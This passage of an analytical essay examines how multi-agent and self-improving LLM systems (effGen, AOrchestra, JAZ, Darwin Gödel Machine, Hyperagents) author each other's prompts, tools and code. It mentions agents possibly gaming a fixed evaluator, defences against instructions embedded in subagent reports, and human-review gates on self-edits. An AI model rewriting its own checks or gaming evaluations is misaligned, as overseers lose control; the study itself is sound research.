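Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, leave the parent even less to decide. In effGen, their framework for small language models, ordinary code determines whether to split a task. It scores the task's complexity from 0 to 10, using the request's word count, certain keywords and other features, and splits the task if the score is at least 7. The model then fills in a form with two to five subtasks, giving each a short description and one of seven labels, such as "research" or "coding". A routine generates the subagent's system prompt from the label. The subagent inherits the parent's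 model and, by default, its tools. It gets half the parent's step limit, so if the parent has 20 steps, a subagent has 10 and a subagent of that subagent has 5. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the current version stores each subagent as a record of settings and does not build a fully independent agent.

Ranked by how much of the governing text the parent writes, from most to least, the four systems compare as follows:

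| System | The parent writes | The parent chooses | The designers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cutscene Agent*, custom mode | the whole system prompt | tools, turn limit | the available tools |
| AOrchestra | subtask, context | model, and tools on GAIA | role, rules, output format |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | the task | one of three system prompts | the three prompts |
| effGen | a short description | one of seven labels | when to split, how a label becomes a prompt |

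The order of the middle two is debatable. The general prompt in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* is four sentences long, much shorter than AOrchestra's templates, so a detailed task message could easily make up most of what a subagent reads. I put AOrchestra higher because its orchestrator writes new instructions for each subagent, while a script reuses one wording many times.

### How coding agents define subagents today

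Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that coding agents now widely support subagents. In the leading products, the share of a subagent's instructions that the parent agent writes is closer to that in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* than in *Cutscene Agent*.

Anthropic's current documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a custom subagent as a stored file that contains a system prompt and settings such as the permitted tools. When Claude delegates a task, it picks a subagent, writes a message describing the task and can also choose the model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked similarly in mid-2026, according to the documentation page *Subagents*. Codex had three built-in agents, let users define more in files, and started subagents only when a user explicitly asked.

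Some systems set the subagents' prompts even earlier. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that assembles all its subagents from stored specifications before the user's first request. Each call to a subagent starts with an empty history.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this division. A subagent runs on stored instructions *m* and a task input *x*, and returns only its last response. The parent writes *x*, so in these products, who wrote the subagent's prompt depends mostly on who wrote *m*.

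An agent can still write the instructions. A Claude Code user can describe a subagent and have Claude write the file, including the whole system prompt. Claude Code normally detects the new file within seconds and uses it for the next delegation. Claude then has as much control over the text as the director has in *Cutscene Agent*, and the text remains after the task ends.

### The dependence graph is a tree

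For a parent with prompt P that writes instructions I₁, I₂ and I₃ for three subagents, the graph has these arrows:

P → I₁  P → I₂  P → I₃

P is the root of the tree because the designer wrote it. The frozen model also has an arrow to each set of instructions, but no agent in the pipeline writes the model. The deletion algorithm removes everything in one round, because P and the model have no incoming arrows and the instructions have no outgoing ones.

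If subagents can start their own subagents, the tree gets deeper. Anthropic allows three layers below the main conversation by default, and Lumer and colleagues also set a default depth limit of 3. OpenAI sets the default to 1, which rules out nesting, and warns that deeper recursion can multiply subagents and costs. One branch with three layers looks like this:

P → I₁ → I₂ → I₃

The first round of deletion removes P and I₃. I₁ then has no writer and I₂ has nothing left to write, so the second round removes both. With more layers, deletion may take more rounds, but it still removes everything. In effGen this follows because the code sets each subagent's depth to its parent's depth plus one, so every arrow leads one level down and no path can return to its starting point.

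This result may seem to come only from counting every subagent as a new component, like counting every version of a file separately. Suppose a reviewer starts a verifier, which starts another reviewer. If we group the subagents by role, the reviewer's instructions seem to help produce the verifier's, and vice versa.

But the second reviewer's instructions are an additional text further down the tree, and they don't replace or repair the first reviewer's. In a slot such as "the planner's prompt", by contrast, each new version replaces the old one. However we group the subagents, none of them rewrites P.

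This makes some faults easy to trace. A mistake in I₁ can spread to I₂ and I₃ but not to P. If the mistake comes from P, correcting P is enough, because the parent writes new instructions in the next run. A stored subagent file is an exception, because a mistake Claude wrote into it stays until someone edits the file.

### Reports that are used once and reports that are kept

The tree leaves out the subagents' reports, which also affect the parent. In the zodiac example, the orchestrator warned its second subagent about the catalogue numbers only because of what the first had found. This might seem to add an arrow from the first subagent's instructions back to the orchestrator's prompt.

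However, the report changed only the orchestrator's work, not its standing instructions. The template for how the orchestrator should delegate was the same after the tenth attempt as before the first. The findings were material that the orchestrator worked into the next instruction and finally into the answer.

The scene in *Cutscene Agent* has a similar role. The harness shows the director the current state of the scene before every step, so a subagent's changes affect what the director does next. But the scene is what the agents are building, and it changes throughout the run.

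This is less clear-cut over a single attempt. A summary in AOrchestra's history stays unchanged during the next attempt and influences the next instruction, so it arguably meets both conditions for a constraint. The instructions and the history then shape each other, which looks like a small loop.

Over a whole run, though, neither stays fixed, because the history grows and the orchestrator writes new instructions for each attempt. Both are gone when the run ends, and the next task starts from the researchers' templates. An engineer who wants to know whether a fault will outlast the run should therefore use the whole run as the time scale. At that scale the reports count as material, not constraints, so neither they nor the single-use instructions belong in the graph.

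Claude Code's designers try to keep a subagent's report from acting as instructions, even within a run. Anthropic explains that the report arrives under a header stating that any instructions in it carry no authority from the user. The report can still influence Claude, but the header separates what the subagent found from what the user wants.

A report can become a lasting constraint if the system stores it and uses it to govern later runs. Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts for 30 days by default, but an old transcript doesn't affect later runs unless someone resumes that subagent.

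Claude Code also has an optional memory through which a subagent can steer its later runs. The subagent writes notes to a file, and the harness puts the beginning of that file into the subagent's system prompt the next time it starts. This adds no loop between two components, because the subagent's definition file affects the notes but the notes don't change the definition file. The notes do affect later notes, but an arrow from a component to itself doesn't count.

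Agents can also turn stored records into instructions for new subagents without creating a loop. Piriyakulkij and colleagues collected successful runs by one set of agents and had a coding agent turn them into instruction packages for 64 tasks. Other agents then used these packages as subagents. The records had a lasting effect, but the new subagents did not rewrite the packages or the original agents' prompts.

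AOrchestra comes closer to a loop in a separate experiment, where the orchestrator's own prompt changes between runs. In each of five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the records of six runs and rewrote the part of the prompt that covers when to delegate and which model to use. When the subagents used a mix of models, accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, or about five more of the 165 questions. The average cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

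Here the records of the subagents' work contribute to a text that governs every later run. The orchestrator's prompt shapes the subagents' instructions, and those instructions may shape the next version of the prompt. To confirm that they do, a tester would have to change the instructions, repeat the runs and check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote the same strategy.

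## When agents write tools and prompts that come back to their authors

In AOrchestra's last experiment, another model read the records of the subagents' work and rewrote the orchestrator's prompt. Many systems are now built mainly to make this kind of revision. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide self-improving agents into those that retrain the model and those that change the prompts, memory and tools around it. They note that the second kind of change is usually faster than retraining and easier to undo.

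A stored tool, skill or prompt can close a loop directly, as when a planner's script shapes the next version of the planner's prompt. It can also close a loop indirectly, by governing a second agent that then writes a prompt or tool for the first. Either way, it has to affect the writing of a prompt or tool, not just the work on a task. An agent that only revises its own notes creates a self-loop (an arrow from a component to itself), which doesn't count toward closure.

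### What a parent reads and what it rewrites

In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built JAZ, a framework in which an agent acts only by writing Python code. The code can start subagents, and everything an agent has seen, including its own history, is a variable the code can pass on. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a parent agent, guided only by a prompt, could improve its subagents in such a simple harness.

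They used 417 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps. The parent ran on GPT-5.4 and had orders not to solve any task itself. The subagents ran on the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The work went in rounds:

1. The parent gives about five tasks to subagents, one each, with a minimal prompt.
2. Each subagent returns its answer and its history, which contains the code it ran, the output and any errors.
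3. The parent submits the answers and receives an evaluation report on each.
4. It reads the histories, especially those of failed tasks, and revises the subagents' prompt and tools.
5. It tries the new versions on another batch, which is larger if the last one went well.

So the parent gets back answers, histories and evaluation reports. These are all data. The parent reads them in order to revise the subagents' prompt and tools, but they don't change the prompt that tells the parent how to revise. Li and colleagues wrote that prompt, and it stays the same for all 417 tasks. If we call it G, the subagents' prompt S and their tools U, the graph has two certain arrows:

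G → S  G → U

This is a chain that starts with the researchers' text, but S and U might still form a loop. When the parent writes a tool, it may add a line to the prompt about when to call the tool, and that line would not exist without it. If subagents that follow the prompt keep repeating the same awkward steps, the parent may also write a tool to replace those steps. If the graph had both arrows, the deletion algorithm would remove G and keep S and U.

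Only the prompt's dependence on the tool is clearly direct, because the parent can see the tool's code while it writes the new line of the prompt. The prompt shapes a subagent's run, and the parent writes the tool only after reading about that run. Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, the tool therefore depends on the prompt indirectly, unless we count a run and the revision that follows it as one process.

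The tools are also optional. In their prompt, the researchers call the subagents' prompt the main lever and tell the parent to remove any tool that doesn't help. A parent could therefore keep revising S without writing any tools, so U at most helps to produce the next S.

Over six runs, the subagents solved an average of 74.2% of the tasks. The same small model averaged 67.5% over three runs when it worked on each task separately and nothing was revised. Five of the six runs scored between 74.6% and 79.6%, but one scored 64.5%, below the average without revision. That run also cost the most, at $38, while the others cost $14 to $22.

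This comparison measures everything the parent did, so it can't confirm any single arrow. A version without the history variable comes a little closer. Each subagent had to write out its own history for the parent, and details went missing. The average score was 71.1%. The standard errors are 2.1 and 1.3 points, so the gap of 3.1 points could easily be chance. The parent also received some history in both versions, so testing whether it needs the histories would require withholding them while letting it continue to revise.

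Li and colleagues also ran ACE, an earlier system in which one model call draws lessons from each run and another adds them to the prompt. ACE, which writes no tools, scored 69.9%. But to limit cost, they let ACE learn from only the first 42 tasks, so its lower score is weak evidence that the tools mattered.

In a second experiment, agents passed instructions to later agents, and nothing returned to the earlier ones. An agent worked through 1,284 tasks from a simulated university semester. Whenever its context window was about 70% full, it passed the remaining tasks to a new subagent, and in one run there had been 69 of these handoffs by the final exam. JAZ passes the original instructions as a variable, so the latest agent can read exactly what the first one read.

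In the version without these variables, each agent had to copy the instructions into the next agent's prompt by hand. Li and colleagues traced one exam question and found that the instructions had disappeared after dozens of handovers. On tasks that required recall from more than 50 tasks earlier, this version scored 32.0%, while JAZ scored 69.9%. Lost instructions explain only part of the difference, because agents in this version also had to maintain their own history. Still, the example shows that a chain of authors can lose the text its first author wrote.

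### Tools that an agent writes for itself

In *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent builds its own tools while it fixes bugs in software projects. It starts with only a command line. Its prompt explains how to write a script and use it as a tool, and after every step it receives a fixed instruction to consider whether a new tool would help.

For example, the agent wrote an editing tool that warns if the text it is meant to replace isn't in the file. The standard command sed gives no warning, so an agent that uses it may wrongly conclude that the edit worked. For a project that catalogues books, the agent wrote a script that displays MARC files, which store publication records in a specialised format, in readable form.

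On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while the same basic agent without custom tools solved 70.6%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the two solved 77.4% and 74.2%. On the 731 harder tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the 43.6% solved by an agent with handcrafted tools.

Xia and colleagues also tested parts of the design on 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks:

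| Version | Tasks solved | Tools written per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool writing | 62% | 0 |
| Tool writing, no message after each step | 64% | 2.92 |
| Full version | 76% | 3.28 |

The 14-point gain is only seven tasks, so the 4.8-point gain on all 500 tasks is a better estimate. The middle row is more surprising. Without the message, the agent wrote nearly as many tools but solved only one more task than it did with no tools. The message may have led to better tools or may have helped simply by making the agent review its work.

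A weak model can perform much worse when it writes its own tools. GPT-5-Nano solved 44% of the same 50 tasks without custom tools and 14% with them, often because it got stuck repeating itself.

When an agent writes a tool and uses it, the tool changes only the agent's conversation, by affecting which commands come next and what they return. The prompt P is the same at the end of the task as at the start, so the graph has one arrow between components, from P to the tool T, and no loop between them. If the agent runs T, sees a fault and revises it, that adds only a self-loop on T.

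Two tools could form a loop of their own if the agent used its editing tool to revise its search tool, and the search tool to find the lines to change in the editing tool. Each would contribute to the other while P stayed fixed. Xia and colleagues report no such pair, and neither tool would be necessary for the other, because the agent can write both with ordinary commands. The loop would also end with the task, when the system discards all custom tools, although Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful ones.

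### Libraries that several agents share

Saving tools for later is a well-established idea. Voyager, an agent from 2023 that acts in a simulated game world, already kept a library of skills. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, adapted Voyager's design to the writing of scientific documents. Their system has four agents:

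- **The Coach** looks at the existing tools and specifies the next one.
- **The Coder** writes the tool and tests it on example documents.
- **The Critic** approves the tool or sends it back with instructions.
- **The Capitalizer** adds the tool to the library, or records that it was too hard to build.

Each agent's prompt states its role, goal and constraints. After every iteration, the harness adds test results and feedback to it. Unlike in JAZ, then, something does return to the standing text of the agents that write. If F is the feedback in the Coder's prompt and L the library, F shapes the next tool, and the tests and comments on that tool become part of F:

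F ⇄ L

The Coach's connection to the library is easier to misread because the Coach's prompt describes the current tool set. That description is just a copy of what the library contains. If we listed it as a separate component, we would turn a self-loop, in which the library affects its own next entry, into a loop between two components.

The returning parts are probably useful rather than necessary. The Coder can write a first tool with no feedback from earlier ones. Without the library, the Coach could still specify tools, though it might ask for one that already exists. Daull and colleagues left experiments that remove agents to future work, and they didn't test the system with an empty library or without stored feedback. But they observed that early mistaken feedback could increasingly affect later iterations, and concluded that the system needs a way to purge it. Their observation is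 some evidence for the arrow from F to L.

Much of that feedback comes from people. A person can change any agent's prompt before the agent answers, or correct, reject or replace the answer afterward. Ten young data scientists, only one of them an expert in language models, guided the system in hour-long sessions. The score measures how closely the generated document resembles a hidden one, and each average comes from three runs.

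| How the hour was divided | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes automatic | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| 60 minutes with people | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 30 minutes with people, then 30 automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| 50 minutes with people, then 10 automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 |

The loop can run without people, but it did best when people started it, though three runs are few and the paper reports no measure of their spread. People may have helped because they know things the agents can't discover, such as which databases are available. Once a participant supplied such information, the Coder wrote valid requests on its next attempt. Participants spent 80% of their time on the Coder's work, 15% on the Coach's and 5% on the Critic's.

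Older self-modifying programs relied on people too. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and threw out unproductive rules.

A library can also serve agents that had no part in writing it. In *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a planner can send a subtask to a tool generator, which searches the existing tools and writes a new one only if none fits. A separate module revises prompts and tool code while the agents work on a task, and saves the results as new versions for later tasks. A tool could therefore affect the tool generator's prompt, but only if its results led the module to revise that prompt. The system scored 89.04% on GAIA's test questions with this module, but that score is for the whole system and doesn't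 show whether any tool affected the generator's prompt in this way.

### Agents that borrow from one another's code

The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) share their experience more directly. Each round starts with two parent agents from an archive, chosen for high scores and for solving different tasks from the others. Each parent adds its code changes so far to a shared pool, along with the log and result of a task it failed. A model reads the pool and suggests improvements for each parent, which then produces a modified version of itself. Each new version joins the archive if it runs and has basic coding ability.

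Weng and colleagues compared this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which each agent learns only from its own history. With about the same number of agents, the best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The differences are large, but Weng and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, and a full run on SWE-bench costs about $13,000.

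The borrowing is also visible in the agents' tools. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool changes. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent without sharing had five, because the other four had appeared in separate branches.

The code of each parent (A and B) helps to write the next version of both. The new versions join the archive as additional agents rather than replacing their parents, so this only resembles the reciprocal writing (A ⇄ B) that closure requires. The next round may start from any two agents in the archive, which produces a family tree in which children have more than one parent. The best agent has 17 ancestors, none of which contains anything that the agent wrote.

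Another experiment comes closer to dependence in the biological sense, which includes repair. Weng and colleagues inserted a bug into an agent's code and paired that agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the system took an average of 1.4 rounds to fix the bug, while an agent working only from its own history took 5.0. The healthy agent's experience made repair much faster but was not necessary for it.

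The experiment also tested only one direction of repair. Showing mutual dependence would require a second test in which the healthy agent later develops a fault and the repaired agent helps fix it.

### Whether two agents rewrite each other's prompts

The clearest loop would be two agents that keep rewriting each other's standing prompts. A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no such system. Researchers usually have one central optimizer rewrite the prompts. In *MASPO* (2026), a separate optimizer reads samples of each agent's work and rewrites that agent's prompt, under instructions to preserve its core role. The optimizer in *GBC* (2026) reads the whole team's outputs and decides which agents need new prompts. In both systems, the agents send data back to the optimizer but don't write its prompt, so the prompts form a tree with the optimizer's at the root.

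Guidance in one agent's prompt can also pass to other agents. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Quamar, Tastan and colleagues, 2026), several agents answer the same problem and review one another's answers. The system then picks one agent as a donor, and the others rewrite their own prompts to include useful guidance from the donor's. On a physics problem, for example, a mathematician agent might adopt a physicist agent's instruction to identify the forces first.

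The agents review each other, but prompts transfer in only one direction, and the donor keeps its original prompt. The rewriting happens once per problem, and the next problem starts with prompts from the original pool. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the system averaged 58.3% across six benchmarks, against 53.6% for a single agent. This gain is evidence for the whole method, including the reviews and a final vote, not for the transfer alone.

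Two recent designs could allow reciprocal writing. *Escher-Loop* (2026) has a population of optimizers that can rewrite both agents and one another. Optimizers A and B would form a loop if A rewrote B, the new B rewrote A, and each new version replaced the old one. However, the paper describes an optimizer as producing a new candidate from a group of existing agents, which resembles the family tree in *Group-Evolving Agents*.

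In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), an agent draws on its team's suggestions to propose changes to shared files. It can write the prompt for a new teammate or edit the team's "constitution". The system then compares the changed team with the current one on held-out tasks. Suppose a rule in the constitution leads the agent to create a teammate, and the teammate later suggests a change to that rule. The constitution and the teammate's prompt would then each have helped shape the other. To confirm this, a tester would have to remove the teammate and check whether the agent still proposed the change.

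The strongest mutual dependence in any of these systems is between a skill and its tests. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, use one agent to write a skill and another to write tests for it. The tester sees the task and the skill's outputs, but never the skill itself. The two texts develop in turns:

1. The first agent writes a skill and runs it.
2. The tester writes tests based on the task and the outputs.
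3. If the skill fails a test, the first agent revises the skill while the tests stay fixed.
4. If the skill passes, the system runs a hidden test that reveals only whether it passed or failed.
5. If the skill fails the hidden test, the tester writes stricter tests.

After the first drafts, the skill changes only in response to the tests, and the tests change only in response to a skill that has passed them. Each is therefore necessary for the other's next version, which isn't true of the tools in JAZ or the shared code in *Group-Evolving Agents*. The skill and the tests affect each other through the skill's outputs and a report on the failed tests, so by Montévil and Mossio's standard the dependence is direct only if we count testing and revision as one process. Both agents also start with instructions that the loop never changes, including a guide to writing skills.

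The resulting skills raised the pass rate on SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, by 40.5 points to 71.1%. Some of that gain may come from the hidden test, which the system can consult up to five times per task. But some kind of feedback seems important. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) cites a finding that models do worse with skills they wrote without feedback from running them than with no skills. When the skill passes the hidden test, the system deploys it without the tests, and the loop between skill and tests ends.

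## When the agent that rewrites agents can itself be rewritten

The agents in CoEvoSkills revise skills and tests, and the parent in JAZ revises prompts and tools, but both follow instructions for revising that only the researchers can change. Other designs let agents change those instructions too. They distinguish a *task agent*, which solves the problem, from a *meta agent*, which modifies and creates agents. If the meta agent can also modify itself, the agents may rewrite even the designer's text at the top of the chain.

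Three designs from overlapping groups of researchers approach this in stages. All of them run roughly the same cycle:

1. Look up earlier agents and their scores in an archive.
2. Write a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on benchmark tasks.
4. Add it to the archive with its score, and start again.

They differ in who does the writing in the second step, and in whose instructions the writer follows.

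### A meta agent that stays the same

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used a meta agent running on GPT-4 to design agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. In each round, the meta agent read the archive, described an idea for a new agent, turned it into code and reviewed the design twice to make sure it was new. If the code failed during testing, the meta agent could try up to five times to repair it. The researchers supplied a small framework for calling the model and formatting prompts, so the meta agent had to write only one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

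After 30 rounds, the best agent solved 53.4% of maths problems in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven hand-designed agents. Earlier agents influenced later ones. For example, the best agent on a benchmark of grid puzzles used an elaborate feedback step combining ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

But this influence runs from the archive to itself. Nothing in the archive changes the prompt that tells the meta agent how to design agents. If G is that prompt and A is the archive, the graph has one arrow between components:

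G → A

The deletion algorithm removes both at once. Hu and colleagues noted that the meta agent is also an agent, so the same method could in principle improve it, but they left this for later work.

### Agents that edit their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did away with the separate meta agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, which can run shell commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

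1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and words it as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
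5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents edit code both to do their task and to modify themselves, so a better editing tool can help with both. The first agent's tool could only overwrite whole files. A later version could replace a chosen piece of text, and agents that inherited it could use it to edit themselves.

In the original experiments, the best agent's score rose over 80 iterations from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent wrote every new agent, much as in the design by Hu and colleagues. The best agent in that version reached 39.0% and 28.0%. Only the writer differed between the two versions, so the comparison is fair evidence that the rewritten agents were better at writing agents. Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with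 a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

A second measure, the share of new agents that could still edit code, is closer to the writing itself. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent did all the writing. It was also 32.5% in a version where agents rewrote themselves but the system kept only the latest one. Self-modification therefore raised the share only when the system also kept an archive.

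The second step of the cycle, in which o1 diagnoses a failure, never changes. The researchers wrote the prompt that tells o1 how to do this, and no agent can edit it. In the graph, an arrow runs from this prompt (D) to the agent's code (C), and none runs back. Zhang and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself, and chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

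The fixed prompt matters more outside programming. It is an instruction to improve coding ability, and the design is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself. Learning to write better poems, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

### Task agent and meta agent in one program

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from that project's lead author, removed the diagnosis step. It combined a task agent and a meta agent in a single program, called a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including itself. It starts with a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the code, and it also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. The task agent starts as a single call to the model.

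The pseudocode for the three designs is almost identical. They differ in how a new agent comes about:

- **Fixed meta agent:** the *first* agent modifies the parent.
- **Darwin Gödel Machine:** a handcrafted step reads the parent and writes an instruction, and then the parent modifies itself by following it.
- **Hyperagents:** the parent modifies itself, with the whole archive to consult.

Zhang and colleagues had each hyperagent work on two tasks at once. In paper review, it reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The training task was to make the robot walk forward, and the test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. They ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives median scores on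 the test tasks.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive, only the latest hyperagent kept | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instruction step | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instruction step adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. Zhang and colleagues note that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Paper review has only two possible answers, and one agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time. Getting the format right is therefore enough to score about 0.5, and the improvement in judgement is closer to 0.2.

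The same goes for the version with a fixed meta agent. Its median of 0.0 suggests that it usually failed to produce usable answers. Staged testing may have made this worse, because an agent that failed a short trial in *either* task scored zero on all the remaining training tasks in both. A promising reviewer could therefore score zero on the remaining reviewing tasks because of a broken reward function.

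The robot task gives a cleaner comparison. The fixed version improved from 0.060 to 0.213, but the full version reached 0.372, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.180 to 0.348 and 0.355 to 0.436). The paper reports p < 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the result presumably comes from a one-sided test or an approximation.

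The last row of the table shows that a person can do the meta agent's job about as well. When the researchers rewrote the instruction step for the new tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the differences were not significant. The robots' behavior still differed visibly. A robot scores 0.348 by standing as tall as it can, while the hyperagents' reward functions almost always taught it to jump.

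It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better design rather than more computation. Zhang and colleagues counted iterations, and an evolved agent may make more model calls in each one. Xie cites a finding that, with equal feedback and computing budgets, automatic changes to a harness do not consistently beat spending more computation on each task. This objection affects claims about performance more than the dependence graph, because a meta agent still helps to write new agents even if they use more computation.

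### Evidence that the meta agent shapes what it writes

Over many iterations, the meta agents acquired parts that the researchers had not given them. These included a tracker that recorded each version's scores and calculated whether they were rising, and a memory file for conclusions and plans. According to one entry in the file, version 55 reviewed papers too harshly and version 64 was more balanced. According to a later entry, version 66 accepted 94% of the papers and got only 52% right, because a change had over-corrected. The next edit gave the task agent explicit grounds for rejection.

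To test whether such additions make a difference, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving more weight to close descendants. They sorted every code change by file to separate the meta agent from the task agent. They could then transfer either one, both or neither, using the starting version of whatever they left out.

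In all four conditions, the meta agent stayed fixed for 50 iterations while it wrote new task agents. The gain is the test score of the best new task agent, chosen on separate validation problems, minus the score of the initial task agent.

| Carried over | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
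| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

Swapping in the evolved meta agent raises the median gain by 0.620 when the task agent is the starting version and by 0.530 when it is the evolved one. Swapping in the evolved task agent raises it by 0.100 with the starting meta agent and by 0.010 with the evolved one. One run that swapped in only the evolved task agent reached 0.56, so an inherited task agent can help, but not reliably.

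This is good evidence for an authoring link from the meta agent to the task agent. The experiment replaces one working meta agent with another and keeps the model, the grading problems and the number of attempts the same, so differences in the results depend on which meta agent was used. Deleting the meta agent, like deleting an orchestrator, would only have stopped the work. The dependence is also direct, because the meta agent itself edits the task agent's code.

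The test compares scores rather than texts, so it can't show which features of the task agents came from the tracker, the memory or anything else in the meta agent. The new task agents also started at 0.0 because their output format was again wrong, so part of the 0.620 must come from fixing that.

A bigger limit is that the meta agent was reset to its initial state at every iteration, so the experiment did not test whether a meta agent helps to write a better meta agent. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, says the feedback loop closes only when a changed procedure for making improvements governs later attempts. To claim recursive gains, one would also have to show that a series of inherited changes makes later attempts at improvement more effective.

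Hyperagents meet the first of these conditions in their normal runs, but there is little evidence that they meet the second. Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on the grading task for 200 iterations with self-modification switched on. Those that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began with the simple starting version reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. The inherited meta agent gave a large advantage when it could not be rewritten, but the simple one caught up when both could be rewritten over 200 iterations.

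### What a hyperagent cannot edit

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and the number and order of its calls to the model. In the main experiments, five things remained out of reach:

- the evaluator that scores each agent
- the task data
- the language model
- the number of iterations
- the rule for selecting parents

Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. Whether a fixed evaluator or model rules out closure is a separate question from whether the editable parts form a loop.

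Newer designs differ in which parts they keep fixed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose meta agent can propose edits to the files that hold its own prompt and procedure, but a fixed core tests every proposal. The core rejects an edit if scores fall by more than a small margin or costs rise by more than half, and it holds any gain above 0.3 for human review. By contrast, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

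In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved one item on their own list, the selection rule, inside the boundary. The handcrafted rule gives each agent a weight and picks parents in proportion to it:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. An agent that scores exactly m has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent with no children that scores 0.2 below m has a weight of about 0.12, slightly more than an agent that scores m and has four children.

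In the editable version, the newest agent's own code picked the parents at each iteration, initially at random. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus for options that have had few trials. Some later added a check for stalled progress. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the self-modified rule and 0.532 with the handcrafted one, but none of the differences was significant.

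For the dependence graph, this experiment is more interesting than its scores suggest. Let M be the meta agent and S the selection rule. M writes S, and S decides which hyperagent, with its own version of M, will produce the next one:

M ⇄ S

The arrow from M to S has strong support, because the starting rule contained nothing like an upper confidence bound and every run produced one. The arrow from S back to M has weaker support. The rule determines which agent becomes a parent, but the scores don't show that the resulting agents differ much from those random selection would have produced. Comparing the meta agents' code under the two rules would test this better than comparing their scores.

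### Versions form a line, types can form a loop

When a hyperagent modifies itself, it produces a second hyperagent, which may produce a third. None contributes to an earlier one, so the individual *versions* form a chain, or a tree if one version produces several others. The deletion algorithm removes all of them, as it does in any graph without loops.

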